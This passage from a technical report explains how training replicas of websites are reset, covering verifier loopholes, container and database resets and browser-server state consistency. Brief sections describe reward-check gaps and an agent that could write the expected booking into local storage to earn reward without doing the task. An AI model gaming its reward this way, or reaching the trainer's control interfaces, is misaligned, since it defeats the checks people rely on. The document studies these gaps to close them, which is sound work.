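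A program produces the list by comparing the final database with the seed database. If the previous attempt had deleted a conversation and the database hadn't been reset, the deletion would appear on the list and the model would attribute it to the current agent. The developers avoid this by resetting the database between attempts. Comparing against a new copy saved just before each attempt would also keep old changes off the list, but the agent would still face a different task from its predecessor. The new copy also wouldn't help if two agents used the database at the same time, because both agents' changes would appear on the list.

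For tasks that only read data, the developers prepare either the correct answer or a database query that produces it. The trainer can rerun the query if the data change, but a stored answer is right only for the state it was computed from.

### Changes that a check misses

Many checks test only for the requested change and can miss additional ones. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested for this in two widely used environments. WorkArena consists of browser tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for jobs such as reporting computer problems. AppWorld's agents call the apps' programming interfaces instead of using a browser, but its checks can also miss additional changes.

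Abrich distinguishes two requirements for success. The postcondition is what must be true at the end, such as each coworker having received a payment request. The frame condition is that everything else must be unchanged. To test the checks, Abrich introduced errors by hand into correct solutions, ran the altered solutions, and examined the stored data separately before running the environment's own check.

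The checks rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or incorrect work, and the other nine were harmless because the field that Abrich left out already contained the right value. The checks were less reliable at catching unrequested changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich sent the last one twice, and the run still passed because the check matches requests to people but doesn't count the requests.

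Abrich examined 16 task templates. In all six tasks built from two of them, a run that repeated the final action still passed the check. A rule that counts the new records fixed both templates. It rejected the six runs that repeated the action and accepted the six correct runs.

Three published training methods, including the one in *Explore More, Drift Less*, use the dinner task and compute rewards from these checks. An attempt that sent a duplicate request would earn the full reward, so in a GRPO group it would get the same advantage as a correct attempt. Training would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates. Abrich didn't train an agent to test this. Agents do repeat the request on their own. In older published test runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request sent the same one twice, though all 29 failed anyway.

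WorkArena tries to detect unrequested changes with a script that sets a warning flag in the page if the agent alters a field that isn't part of the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the flag. When Abrich ran the check only once, after submission, all 36 valid runs with an extra field passed. Running it after every field detected every extra field that the agent filled in first, and every extra drop-down menu filled in last. It still passed all eight runs in which the extra field was filled in last and was a text box or a field that links to another record. The browser signals a change in these fields only when the cursor leaves them, which here happened on the click that submitted the form. A modified check that stored the flag outside the page rejected all 12 altered runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

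These figures don't measure how often the checks fail in practice, because Abrich read the checks' code first and designed errors to get past them. But even rare misses matter if the server isn't fully reset. Abrich cites a user who read WorkArena's code and concluded that its check for deleting a record would also accept the deletion of unrelated records. An agent could then earn full reward while deleting a record that the next attempt needs.

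AppWorld resets its database for every run, so changes from one run don't carry over to the next. Abrich's WorkArena runs took place on a hosted ServiceNow system that other people could also use. WorkArena creates a new user for each attempt and cleans up afterwards, and Abrich checked for anything that user had left behind. Neither step covers changes made by anyone else, so if another person edits a record, the edit is still there when the next attempt begins.

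## How is the server put back to its starting state, and what does that cost?

WorkArena's clean-up removes only what one user created. Whoever hosts a replica can do better, because they control the whole server and can replace everything on it. This is easier with a small imitation of a website, which may keep all its data in one file, than with a full installation of GitLab, which spreads its data over several programs and folders.

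### How the replica is built

A reset of WebArena has to restore all the data that Zhou and colleagues put into its open-source programs, including the users' histories. They took products for the shop from sources such as WebShop, and for GitLab they sampled at least ten repositories in every programming language. The shop's customer has placed more than 35 orders over two years, and the GitLab user maintains several popular projects and a few private ones.

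Resetting programs like Magento and GitLab is difficult because their developers designed them to run for years without losing data. An application's data can also take up a lot of space. Zhou and colleagues limited their map to the northeastern United States because of storage constraints.

Newly written imitations are much smaller. The average site in *WebHarbor* has about 37 pages and 6,600 lines of code, and it stores its data with SQLite, which keeps an entire database in one ordinary file. The replicas for Fara-1.5 and those in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* are also new applications with their own databases.

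A trainer can also vary the starting contents from task to task. CUA-Gym, a collection of 98 generated sites, supplies a starting state for each task, according to *WebHarbor*. One of its tasks asks the agent to comment on every open pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) whose automatic checks are failing, unless somebody has already done so. The task needs several pull requests with failing checks, and ideally one that already has the comment. If all tasks share a seed state, the site's developers have to fit these records in with those for every other task. With a separate state for each task, they can include only the relevant records, and a reset reloads that state. However, a person or a program has to write each state.

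Recorded traffic like *MintAct*'s needs no server reset at all, and opening a fresh browser is enough to start again.

### Deleting the container

WebArena's sites run in Docker, a program that runs other software in containers, which are isolated running copies of a program and its files. Each container starts from a fixed stored image. Zhou and colleagues made one image per site, containing everything the site needs, including its code, database and supporting software.

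Replacing the container resets the site because Docker never changes the image. When a running site alters a file, Docker stores the altered version in a separate layer, and deleting the container deletes that layer too. The new container starts with the original orders, posts and repositories. The user doesn't need to know where Magento or GitLab keeps its data, as long as all of it is inside the container. Data in a folder outside the container would survive the deletion, but WebArena's images don't rely on such folders.

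The restart takes between a few seconds and a minute, depending on the site. The database and web server inside the container have to start again before the site can respond to a browser.

The images are big. *Environments*, a page in ServiceNow's documentation for WebArena-Verified, lists the sizes of four of them and of slimmed-down versions with the same content and functions.

| Site | Original image | Slim image |
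|---|---|---|
| Shop's administration panel | 19.9 GB | 4.98 GB |
| Shop | 117 GB | 17.8 GB |
| Forum | 107 GB | 19 GB |
| GitLab | 155 GB | 34 GB |

Together, the four images shrink from about 399 GB to 76 GB. A machine needs only one copy of each image, however many containers it starts, so running more rollouts on it doesn't increase this storage.

The slim images take time to start. The forum's image stores its data in compressed archives and unpacks them when a container first starts, which takes two to three minutes. The administration panel takes about 30 seconds. A trainer who deleted the forum's container after every rollout would wait two to three minutes each time, unless a new container was already running.

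WebArena-Verified also lets a trainer reset a site without deleting its container. ServiceNow's *Environment Control* describes a small control server that runs inside each container, next to the website. The training program sends it HTTP requests to check whether the site is working, reset it or change its settings. This helps on cloud services that don't give customers direct access to Docker. It also means the trainer doesn't have to maintain separate setup commands for each version of each site. Each additional copy of the Magento shop, for example, must have its own web address set before anyone can use it.

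ServiceNow doesn't report how long this kind of reset takes. Its example sends the reset request without a password, and the control server also has a web page with buttons for stopping and restarting the site. A trainer should therefore make sure the agent's browser can't reach the control server.

### Copying only what changes

Resetting by deleting containers takes a lot of time and disk space when hundreds of agents each need their own shop. Docker's storage uses copy-on-write, so containers share data until one of them changes it, but Docker copies whole files. If the shop changes one row in a large database file, which may be several gigabytes, Docker has to copy the entire file into the container's own layer.

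WebServ, the system by Lu and colleagues, replaces Docker with Incus, another program for running containers. Incus can use file systems that apply copy-on-write to blocks, the small fixed-size pieces in which a disk stores its files. A reset then works as follows:

1. The trainer prepares one copy of the shop's storage in its starting state.
2. For each rollout, Incus makes a clone that refers to the same blocks, so almost nothing is copied.
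3. When the agent adds a product to the cart, the file system writes new versions of the affected blocks, and only this clone uses them.
4. After the rollout, Incus deletes the clone and its changed blocks, and the prepared copy is still in its original state.

Lu and colleagues compared this with an ordinary Docker setup, but only for the shop, on a rented server with 128 virtual processors and 1,024 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). The shop launched in 1.78 seconds and took up 28 MiB of additional storage with Incus, compared with 8.96 seconds and 6.78 GiB with Docker. Memory use was about the same, at 1.74 GiB for Incus and 1.63 GiB for Docker.

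The storage saving matters more than the seven seconds. Each training step in WebServ collects 200 rollouts and takes about 12 minutes, so even a nine-second launch would be a small part of it if the containers started in parallel. Launching 200 shops writes about 1,200 GiB to disk with Docker, or 6 GiB per shop, but only about 5.5 GiB in total with Incus. Lu and colleagues identify this disk traffic as the main obstacle to running more containers. They didn't train an agent with the Docker setup, though, so it's unclear how much time Incus saves over a whole training run.

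Some of their other statements don't fit these measurements. They say startup takes less than a second, but their own average is 1.78 seconds. They also say launching the shop with Docker takes about a minute, but it took about nine seconds in their test. Perhaps the container starts after nine seconds, but the shop inside it needs longer before it can serve pages. If so, the 1.78 seconds may leave out some waiting too.

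Lu and colleagues' claims about scale also vary. They report running more than 200 containers at once on a single machine, and their training run used up to 512 across four machines, or 128 on each if spread evenly. They also write that WebServ can handle "thousands of parallel rollouts on a single host". That is doubtful for the shop, because about 590 copies at 1.74 GiB each would fill the test machine's memory, before counting any browsers. Copy-on-write on disk doesn't reduce this memory use, because each copy still runs its own database and web server.

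### Replacing one database file

Copying the seed database file can be enough to reset a site built on SQLite. *WebHarbor* does this at the start of each rollout. It also saves a snapshot that the agent can't change, so the checking program can compare the final database with the initial one.

In their extended replicas, Zhang and colleagues also redirect the imitated website's address to the local copy, so an agent that visits the usual address reaches the replica.

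*WebHarbor* requires the working database to be identical to the seed, byte for byte, after these resets. This is easy to test because each database is a single file. One mistake the test catches is in the site's startup code, which runs functions that fill an empty database with products and users. If the data already exist, a function that checks each product and skips those already there may still finish by telling SQLite to save, which can alter the file's internal bookkeeping even when there is nothing to save. *WebHarbor*'s instructions to its coding agents therefore require each function to stop before it writes anything if its data are already present.

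Under an exact-match rule, any difference from the starting state means the reset was faulty, so nobody has to decide which differences are harmless. A difference in bookkeeping, for example, counts even though it wouldn't matter to an agent shopping for a camera.

The builders also change something through the website, restart the site without resetting it, and check that the change is still there. A site that lost its data at every restart would pass the reset test but wouldn't behave like a real website.

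A *WebHarbor* reset takes 6.68 seconds on average, with a median of 6 seconds, and nine out of ten resets finish within 9 seconds. This is much longer than copying a small file should take, because the time includes transferring data and managing the sandbox in which the site runs. Starting a new sandbox takes only slightly longer, 7.43 seconds on average, which suggests that this overhead accounts for most of the reset time.

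The reported times don't establish that WebServ's large shop resets faster than *WebHarbor*'s small sites, because they measure different things. Lu and colleagues timed the launch of a container on one machine, while the *WebHarbor* team timed the whole operation, measured from the training program. Neither team tested the other's system.

*WebHarbor*'s training run had 100 rounds of 240 rollouts each. At 6.68 seconds per reset, the 24,000 resets would take about 45 hours one after another. The actual delay is much shorter because sandboxes work in parallel. With 100 sandboxes, it would be less than half an hour.

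### What a database reset leaves behind

Replacing the database restores the starting state only if the database holds everything a browser agent can change. *WebHarbor* therefore requires its coding agents to put products and other records in the database, rather than have the site read them from separate files while it runs. Images stay outside the database, but they are part of the site's fixed contents.

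Large programs also store data outside the database. GitLab's database records which projects exist and who may use them, but GitLab stores the repositories, with their files and past versions, separately on disk. If an agent completes WebArena's museum task and the trainer restores only the database, the file in the repository still contains the first agent's route, so the next agent could pass without doing anything.

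Restoring only the database causes trouble if the agent has created a repository in GitLab. The repository's files are still on the disk, but GitLab has no record of the project.

WebArena's forum similarly stores its posts in a database and the pictures submitted with them in separate files. In ServiceNow's slim version, the database archive takes up about 1.6 GB and the pictures about 6 GB. If a reset of the forum fails, the troubleshooting advice is to check that both archives exist.

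Other leftovers are harder to see because they are copies of data that the reset has already corrected:

- A search index is a separate list that a site uses to find things quickly. If an agent working as a shop employee renames a product, the index takes in the new name. After a reset of the database alone, a customer's search may still find the product under a name that no longer appears on its page.
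- A cache holds finished results so that the server doesn't have to compute them again. Magento's cache includes whole pages, so an old page with the previous agent's price can outlast the reset.
- A queued job is work that the server has put off until later, such as sending an email or recalculating a total. If the reset doesn't clear the queue, a job from the previous rollout may run during the next one and change the restored database.

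A trainer can clear these leftovers by stopping the background programs, emptying the queues and caches, restoring the database and files, and rebuilding the search index. Each step takes time, and it's easy to forget one. Deleting the container removes all the leftovers because they are inside it. This is a good reason to accept slower resets for a program like GitLab, or to use block-level copy-on-write, which also restores the entire storage.

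ServiceNow's advice for the shop's administration panel mentions only a database archive. The reset may still cover the index and the caches, since the control software could handle them in another way. A trainer can check by renaming a product, resetting the site and searching for the new name.

No method of restoring storage resets the server's clock. If a task asks for all orders from the past month and the seed state's latest order is from September, the correct answer in December is that there are none. *WebHarbor* has the site use a fixed reference date for tasks that depend on today's date. Trainers who use existing software would have to set a false date for the whole server or avoid such tasks.

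### Separate users on one server

OSWorld 2.0 separates agents by their user_id cookies instead of giving each one its own server. In a design like this, a new attempt can get a new identifier and a new set of starting records, so nothing has to restart and the other agents can carry on.

Serving a hundred users from one application mainly saves memory, because it needs only one web server and one database. A hundred copies of WebServ's shop would need about 174 GiB.

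But this works only if everything an agent can change belongs to a particular user. An inbox or a shopping cart does, but public reviews, stock counts and a forum's list of top posts normally don't. If two agents buy the last pair of shoes, separate carts won't prevent the conflict. The developers would have to give each agent its own stock, reviews and search results.

That is practical for an application they are writing themselves. It would be very hard to add to Magento or GitLab, where real users are supposed to see each other's changes. Opening a new customer account for each attempt wouldn't solve the problem either, because the trainer would also have to copy the customer's past orders. And if the shared server crashes, every agent's attempt fails.

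### Do resets cost little?

Zhou and colleagues argued that restarting containers has a "non-negligible but small impact" on how long a test takes, because many tasks only read data and need no reset, and because the language model is slow anyway. *NorthCUA Technical Report* counts 374 tasks that write data. If each needs one reset, the resets take a little over six hours in total at one minute each, or about half an hour at five seconds each.

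In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade and colleagues timed the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, which use a shop, a forum and a classified ads site. They ran the original software with and without resets, then ran their improved version with five environments in parallel.

| Run | Total time | Average per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original software, no resets | 2 days 20 h 9 min | 4 min 31 s |
| Original software, with resets | 3 days 18 h 31 min | 5 min 58 s |
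| Improved software, five in parallel, with resets | 12 h 13 min | 50 s |

In the original software, resets added more than 22 hours, or about a third. That is nearly a minute and a half per task, more than the one-minute upper limit that Zhou and colleagues gave for a site. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a task may involve more than one site and VisualWebArena's sites are not all the same as WebArena's. Andrade and colleagues don't give the model or the hardware for these runs, or say whether they reset the sites before every task or only when necessary.

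The third run was about seven times as fast as the second, although it had only five environments. Five copies of the original software would have taken at least 18 hours with resets, and more than 13 and a half hours even if the resets had taken no time. The improved software must therefore have been faster at the tasks, the resets or both. Each of its environments needed about four minutes per task including the reset, which is less than the original software needed for the task alone.

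Andrade and colleagues made several changes that could explain this. The new software waits until a page or a reset is ready, and the image-captioning model now runs on a hosted service. They don't report how much time each change saved. Their result shows that a test with resets can still finish much sooner, but it doesn't show that the resets themselves became fast.

Part of the original difficulty was that the task files were tied to particular Docker containers, so nobody could simply start a second copy of the shop and send half the tasks to it. Andrade and colleagues had to rewrite the code that described the tasks before they could run several environments or reset them properly.

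BrowserGym, the testing software by Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, needs fewer resets because it resets the server only between agents. Its routine prepare_backend checks the server's address and login details, then restores the containers to their initial state. For WebArena, one reset therefore covers 812 tasks, and only the order of the tasks limits how much the changes made in one task affect later ones.

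This is a reasonable compromise for a test, but it can cause problems when a task is repeated after a technical fault. BrowserGym's companion program, AgentLab, automatically repeats tasks that failed this way, up to three times. If the connection drops just after an agent submits a form, and nobody resets the server before the task is repeated, the new attempt starts with the form's changes already in place.

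This compromise doesn't suit training, because the agent attempts each task repeatedly. The share of time spent on resets also depends on how fast the agent is. A reset of 88 seconds makes up about a quarter of the six minutes per task in Andrade and colleagues' second run. A faster agent that finished each task in one minute would spend more time waiting for resets than working.

Trainers can avoid much of this wait by preparing some environments while agents use others. Zhang and colleagues do this with the desktops their agent trains on, using 70 machines that can each run 16 desktops at a time. Each machine can also prepare up to four more and finish processing up to eight whose rollouts have ended. These separate limits keep a burst of startups from using up the machine's resources while other agents are working.

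The model also trains on completed rollouts while others are still running, so a slow reset delays training only if too few rollouts are ready. The drawback is that the rollouts are slightly out of date. On average, the model had been updated 2.7 more times by the time it trained on a rollout, and Zhang and colleagues set the limit at three.

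## Why must cookies, local storage and server records be restored together?

Restoring the server resets only part of a replica, because the browser also stores data. Suppose an agent puts a pair of shoes in the cart of WebArena's shop, and the trainer then restores the server but starts the next rollout in the same browser. The server's cart is now empty, but the counter at the top of the page can still show one item. If the next agent's task is to put those shoes in the cart, it may see the counter and conclude that the task is already done. The check then finds no shoes in the database, and the agent fails.

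The environment's state after step *t* is a pair, (*S*ₜ, *B*ₜ), where *S* is the server-side state and *B* is the browser-side state. Every rollout should begin from (*S*₀, *B*₀). If the first agent takes seven steps and only the server is reset, the second agent begins from (*S*₀, *B*₇), a combination that never existed during the first rollout.

Cookies and local storage may be on a different machine from the server records. *AMBER* runs its websites and browsers on separate hosts, so restarting a site or closing a browser leaves the other unchanged. The trainer has to reset both and make sure they match.

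### Where the data are

A website can store data in at least seven places, five of them in the browser.

| Store | Where | What it holds | How long it lasts | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Browser | Small values that go to the server with each request, such as a session identifier | Until a set date, or until the browser closes | Expiry, the site, a new browser |
| Local storage | Browser | Data that a site's scripts keep between pages, such as a copy of the cart | No expiry date | The site's scripts, a new browser |
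| Session storage | Browser | Data for a single tab | Until the tab closes | Closing the tab, the site's scripts |
| IndexedDB | Browser | Larger collections of records, such as messages for reading offline | No expiry date | The site's scripts, a new browser |
| Page memory | Browser | Running scripts, open menus, half-completed forms | Until the user reloads or leaves the page | Reloading, moving to another page, a crash |
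| Server sessions | Server | Which browser is logged in, and as whom | Until logout or a period of inactivity | Logout, expiry, a server reset |
| Database | Server | Products, customers, orders, saved carts | Until something changes it | A later change, a server reset |

Despite its name, session storage is separate from the server's record of who is logged in. Browsers keep session storage when the user reloads a page in the same tab, although *Authentication*, a documentation page for the widely used browser-control program Playwright, describes it as not lasting across page loads.

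Cookies on the same site can have very different lifetimes. According to Magento's *Cookie Reference*, a cookie describing the customer's data lasts until the browser closes, while one recording the chosen store version and language lasts a year. Adobe's *Cookie law compliance* lists separate session cookies for shoppers (PHPSESSID) and store staff (admin), so an agent can be logged in to the administration panel but logged out of the shop.

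A browser also has a cache of downloaded files, a history of visited pages and a set of open tabs. Playwright keeps these separate for each browser session. It holds them in memory unless the user asks for a persistent profile, which is saved to a folder on disk. A trainer who uses a persistent profile has to clear or replace that folder between rollouts.

### An old browser with a reset server

Magento divides a customer's personal data into sections, one of which is the cart. It keeps a copy of each section in local storage, and a cookie named section_data_ids holds a timestamp for each copy. When a page loads, a script from Magento decides whether to use these copies or request new ones:

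- If a cookie named mage-cache-sessid is missing, the script deletes all the copies.
- If a section's timestamp in the cookie differs from the one in local storage, or the copy is missing, the script requests that section from the server.
- If the copy of the cart has reached its maximum age, by default 60 minutes, the script requests the cart again.

These rules compare the browser's data only with other data in the browser or with the time, and don't check whether the cart has changed on the server. After a server reset, the old cookie still matches the old copy, so the script accepts the copy. *understanding the limitations of sectionsxml*, an explanation of this part of Magento for programmers, calls the cookie a "rudimentary" way of telling when a copy is out of date.

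The result depends on what the trainer leaves in the browser. The table covers the case where the server's cart is empty after the reset and less than an hour has passed.

| What remains in the browser | What the script does | What the counter shows |
|---|---|---|
| Old cookies and old local storage | Finds matching timestamps and uses the copy | The old number |
| Old local storage only | Finds no mage-cache-sessid cookie and deletes the copies | Nothing, which is right for an empty cart |
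| Old cookies only | Finds a timestamp without a copy and requests the cart | The server's number, zero |

This follows from the script's code, and other versions of the shop may behave differently. But it suggests that the counter may be correct if a trainer clears half of the browser's data, and wrong if the trainer clears none of it.

An outdated cart counter can mislead even an agent that ignores it at first. If the agent adds the shoes anyway, the script requests the cart again and the server returns a count of one. The counter showed 1 before the click and still shows 1 after it, so the agent may think the click failed and add a second pair.

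The old browser also still has its login cookie. If the reset deleted the session from the server, the cookie's identifier no longer matches anything there, and the shop treats the agent as an anonymous visitor. The page may still greet the customer by name, because the greeting can come from local storage. The agent then clicks "My Orders" and lands on a login form.

A normal logout wouldn't leave this contradiction. Adobe shows how a logout can mark every section as out of date, so the browser drops its copies. A server reset sends no such signal. The 60-minute limit applies to the cart, and the other sections generally stay unchanged until a user action updates them.

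Sometimes an old reference points to the wrong record instead of a missing one. This is very unlikely with session identifiers, which are long and random. But many databases number orders and customers consecutively, and a full reset restores the counter too. If the previous agent's order was number 191, the next agent's may be as well. A tab left open on the old order's page would then show the new order after a reload.

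The age limit on the cart can cause problems when trainers change the server's date, as tasks about recent orders may require. The timestamp comes with the server's reply, but the script compares it with the browser's clock. If the server's date is in September and the browser's is in December, every copy looks too old, so the shop requests the cart on each page, which wastes a little time. If the browser's clock is far behind the server's, an outdated copy can last much longer than an hour. Setting both to the same date avoids these problems.

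### A fresh browser with an old server

Using a new browser with an old server causes different problems. The new browser has no login cookie, so the agent starts logged out, even if the task assumes it is logged in. The agent may have to take several steps to log in, and it can't log in at all without the password.

The previous agent's order is still on the server. If that agent was logged in, the shop also saved its cart with the customer's account. The new agent may see an empty cart on the first page, then log in and find shoes that the previous agent added. If its task is to buy only a camera, it has to notice the shoes and remove them before checking out. An anonymous visitor's cart also stays in the database, but the new browser doesn't have the cookie that identifies it.

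The first page won't reveal most of this. A logged-out shop with an empty cart looks exactly like a clean start.

Live sites sometimes log people out without warning. A trainer can prepare an agent for this by starting every attempt at a task with an expired login, just as every attempt can start with a repository name that is already taken.

### Saved logins and when to renew them

Many tasks in WebArena, by Zhou and colleagues, depend on a particular user's account, so they need a logged-in browser. Beforehand, a script completes each site's login form and saves the resulting cookies in a file. When a task begins, the test program opens a new browser and loads the file, so the agent's first page shows the right user.

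The file contains only the browser's half of the login. The other half is the session on the server, and the saved cookie works only as long as that session exists. The trainer has to create a new file in several situations:

- The reset has returned the server to a time before the login, which removes the session.
- The session has expired through inactivity, or the cookie has passed its own expiry date.
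- An agent has logged out in an earlier rollout, and nobody has reset the server since.
- The site has moved to a different address. Cookies belong to a host name, and local storage belongs to the full combination of protocol, host name and port.

WebArena's test program reruns the login script just before each task that needs a login, without checking which of these applies. This takes a few seconds, but the cookie and the session are both new.

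Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues take a similar approach in BrowserGym. Each task has a setup routine that starts from a blank page and typically logs in, creates any records the task needs and opens the starting page. A separate routine resets the containers. Running it after setup may delete the session that setup has just created.

The trainer can also log in once and then save the server and the browser together. The server's seed state then contains the session and the browser file contains the matching cookie, so every reset restores both. But resetting doesn't turn back the clock, so a session saved last month may already have expired when the server starts. The trainer would have to lengthen the session's lifetime or hold the server's date fixed.

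### What Playwright saves

Playwright can save a browser's data to a file and use it to create a new browser context, an isolated environment inside the browser with its own cookies and storage. The saved data can include cookies, local storage, IndexedDB and passkeys (stored keys that replace a password).

The saved file's contents depend on how the trainer saves it. Playwright's *Storage & Authentication*, which covers the command-line version, describes saving the "full browser state" but defines that as cookies and local storage. For the main version, the documentation's example specifies only where to put the file. A copy of Playwright's test code on GitLink, a code-sharing site, turns on an option to include IndexedDB. If a replica uses IndexedDB, the trainer should therefore open the saved file and check that the IndexedDB data are there.

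Playwright has no built-in function for saving session storage. Its documentation says sites rarely keep login information there, and provides a few lines of code that save the data and restore it when a page opens. The code runs only on the site named in it, so a task that uses two sites needs a version for each.

The saved file doesn't contain page memory either. A new context has the user's cookies, but not the half-typed address, the open menu or the other tabs. This hardly matters at the start of a task, because the trainer can open the first page, but a rollout that has to begin halfway through a form needs other methods.

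Copying only the login cookie may also not be enough. Suppose the seed state of the Magento shop includes one item in the customer's cart, and the trainer loads only the login cookie, PHPSESSID, into an empty browser. The server recognizes the customer, but the browser has no section_data_ids cookie, so the script finds no outdated section and doesn't request the cart. The cart counter then stays empty unless another part of the page requests the cart. Loading all the cookies and local storage saved at the same moment avoids this.

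### Logging in with a header

WebArena-Verified lets a browser log in to the shop's administration panel without a saved cookie. The training program has Playwright add a header, a line of extra information, to the browser's requests. In ServiceNow's example, the header is called X-M2-Admin-Auto-Login and contains the administrator's user name and password. An added module in the shop software reads the header, logs the browser in and sets new cookies. Without the header, the same request leads to the login page.

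This avoids the problem of deleted sessions because the header contains the login details themselves. The administrator's account is part of the seed state, so the password is valid after every reset. The trainer does not need to check whether a saved file is older than the server's sessions.

However, the method doesn't clear old data from local storage, so the trainer still needs a new browser. The agent gets no practice at logging in, and tasks that involve logging out make little sense when the next request logs the agent in again. Playwright also adds the header to requests for any other site the agent visits in that browser. That is harmless when the password belongs to an invented administrator and all the sites are replicas, but a trainer shouldn't use this method with a real account.

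### Keeping all the changeable data in one place

Browser and server state mostly don't need to be restored together if only one of them stores anything the agent can change. *REAL* (Garg, Caples et al., 2025) uses this design for its 11 imitations of popular websites, including Airbnb, Gmail and Uber. The server sends everyone the same pages and fixed data. When an agent books a room or sends an email, the site records it in the browser's local storage, where it survives reloads and is available in other tabs.

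Each site has an address, /clear, that resets local storage to its default contents, and another, /finish, that shows what has changed since the start. For tasks that change something, the reward is 1 if the changes match every expected value exactly, and 0 otherwise. The user is already logged in to each site, so there is no session to lose, and the dates and time zones are fixed.

This makes resets simple. Each new browser starts with a fresh copy of the site, and a hundred agents can use the same server without affecting each other. Saving local storage also saves everything the agent has changed on the site, which is not true of Magento or GitLab.

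But a site of this kind has no shared data. If one agent sends an email, a second browser has no record of it, so it is hard to imitate tasks in which several people work on the same project. Agents also don't encounter expired logins or the delays of a real database, although Garg and colleagues' sites have settings that simulate slow responses and errors.

The agent can also reach the data that determine its reward. Some agents in REAL have low-level control of the browser and can run any script in the page. Such an agent could write the expected booking into local storage without using the booking form. *OSWorld 2.0* lists browser storage among the places where an agent might earn credit this way, and reports inspecting rollouts for it. An agent limited to clicking and typing would find it much harder to alter the storage directly.

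Checks can be wrong even when all the data is in one place. *WAREX* (2025), a study of how reliable web agents are when things go wrong, used all 112 of REAL's tasks and relied on REAL's language-model judge because the judge was more accurate than the fixed checks of local storage.

*InfiniteWeb* (2026) uses local storage in a similar way for training. It generates websites automatically and has a language model write the checks, which read values such as the selected product from local storage. If the existing values aren't enough to tell whether the agent has finished, the generator adds new ones.

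Other developers keep the data on the server but create them together with the browser's identifier. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), the identifier is part of the page's address, so this design needs no cookie, unlike that of OSWorld 2.0. The server keeps an initial and a current version of the data for each identifier, and the trainer's program can replace, extend or reset them. The interface for changing the data is at the same web address as the site, so the trainer has to keep the agent from using it.

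BreakingWeb, the collection of seven sites in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), separates the two more strictly. When a session begins, the server builds its data from the task and a number called a seed. The same task and seed always produce byte-for-byte identical data. The server also keeps an unchangeable copy for checking the result. The website and the trainer use separate sets of addresses, and the trainer's set requires a secret that the agent doesn't have.

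These designs suit sites that developers write from scratch. Existing programs such as Magento store data both in the browser and on the server, so a trainer who uses them has to keep the two consistent.

### The agent's history has to match as well

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule. It studies how agents that use tools such as command lines and databases can undo mistakes, not how to train browser agents, but the problem is similar. In one example, an agent cleans up records in a remote database and writes a report about it on its own computer. Restoring only the computer removes the report but leaves the changes in the database.

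Their first requirement is cross-state consistency, which means that the saved local and remote states must both reflect what the agent could observe at a single point in time. Otherwise, the two can describe an environment "that never existed". A replica must therefore restore cookies, local storage and server records from the same moment.

Planarian enforces this when it saves a state. It waits for running commands to finish and blocks new ones. It then freezes the agent's programs, saves their memory and files, and records how many requests the remote service has handled. The result counts as a valid saved state only if every part succeeds.

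Server records are hard to restore when someone else owns the service. Planarian therefore saves instructions for reversing each request, for example by copying a database row before the agent changes it. To restore an earlier state, it undoes the requests in reverse order, and it rejects any request it can't reverse. On a replica, the trainer can just replace the database.

Guo and colleagues also require what they call context consistency, which concerns the agent's own history. A language model chooses its next action partly from a record of its earlier actions and their results. If the environment returns to an earlier state but the record doesn't, the record describes things that no longer exist. An agent whose history includes "added the shoes to the cart" may go straight to the checkout and find the cart empty.

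Planarian keeps the history and adds a note describing the restored state and what happened after it last time. This helps an agent recover from a mistake, because the agent should remember what didn't work. It is usually wrong for training, because a second attempt that began with notes from the first would be an attempt at a different problem, and comparing their rewards would be unfair. An attempt should have an empty history if it starts from the beginning, and only the history up to step *t* if it starts after step *t*. The pair becomes a triple, (*S*ₜ, *B*ₜ, *H*ₜ), where *H* is the history, including any notes the agent keeps outside its prompt.

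*CUA-Sandbox* applies the first requirement to browser and desktop agents. It lets many agents share running software but gives each one a private set of data. Each version of the data has a generation number, and a reset moves the database, the files and the browser profile to the next generation together. The system copies essential data, such as the database, but may rebuild search indexes and caches if that is more efficient. It creates temporary items, such as the connection to the display, from scratch.

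The generation number also protects against late requests. Suppose an agent clicks "Place Order" just before its time runs out, and the request is still on its way when the trainer resets the shop. Without protection, the order could end up in the clean database. CUA-Sandbox first stops accepting new actions and lets unfinished work end. It then prepares the new data, checks that every part is ready, and switches over in one step. It rejects any request from the old generation that arrives later. If the preparation fails, the old generation stays in place, so no agent works with a mixture of old and new data.

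An agent trained in CUA-Sandbox succeeded on 13.05% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 12.93% for one trained in ordinary Docker containers. Both succeeded on 27.03% of VisualWebArena's tasks. This suggests that the coordinated resets and shared software did no harm. The comparison doesn't measure how much damage mismatched states would cause, because neither agent was deliberately trained on them.

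### An order for a safe reset

The following order combines the procedures of CUA-Sandbox and Planarian with what the Magento examples show. No single source gives it in this form.

1. **Stop the agent and close the browser.** An open page can keep sending requests, so it must not be running when the clean server starts. The trainer should also let unfinished requests and queued jobs end, or delete them. Planarian similarly stops the agent's programs before it restores anything.
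2. **Restore the server.** This includes the database, files, search index, caches and sessions. If the seed state contains a saved login, its session has to come back too.
3. **Check the server's health.** A home page that loads isn't enough, since a cache can deliver it while the database is still starting. A better check reads a known record, such as the customer's latest order.
4. **Open a new browser and load the matching state.** The trainer can load cookies and local storage saved at the same moment as the server, log in again, or use a login header. Logging in before step 2 would risk creating a session that the reset then deletes.
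5. **Verify the first page.** The program should check the address, the user's name and the cart counter, and compare the counter with the cart in the database. It then gives the agent the page, along with a history that matches it.

If the last check fails, the trainer should discard the browser and repeat the reset before the agent takes its first step.

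## How can training start in the middle of a task, just before a risky action?

A reset usually returns a replica to the first page of a task, but a trainer can also set up a later point in the task and start attempts there. Suppose an agent using WebArena's copy of GitLab has opened a repository's settings, clicked the delete button and typed the repository's name into the confirmation box, as GitLab requires. One more click deletes the repository. To learn when that click is right, the agent has to see this screen many times, but attempts that start on the home page rarely get that far.

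### How rarely full attempts reach the risky step

If 2% of full attempts reach the confirmation box (an invented figure), a trainer needs about 50,000 attempts to collect 1,000 visits. Even at one minute each, that takes more than 800 hours of browser time, and 49,000 of the attempts give the agent no practice at the decision.

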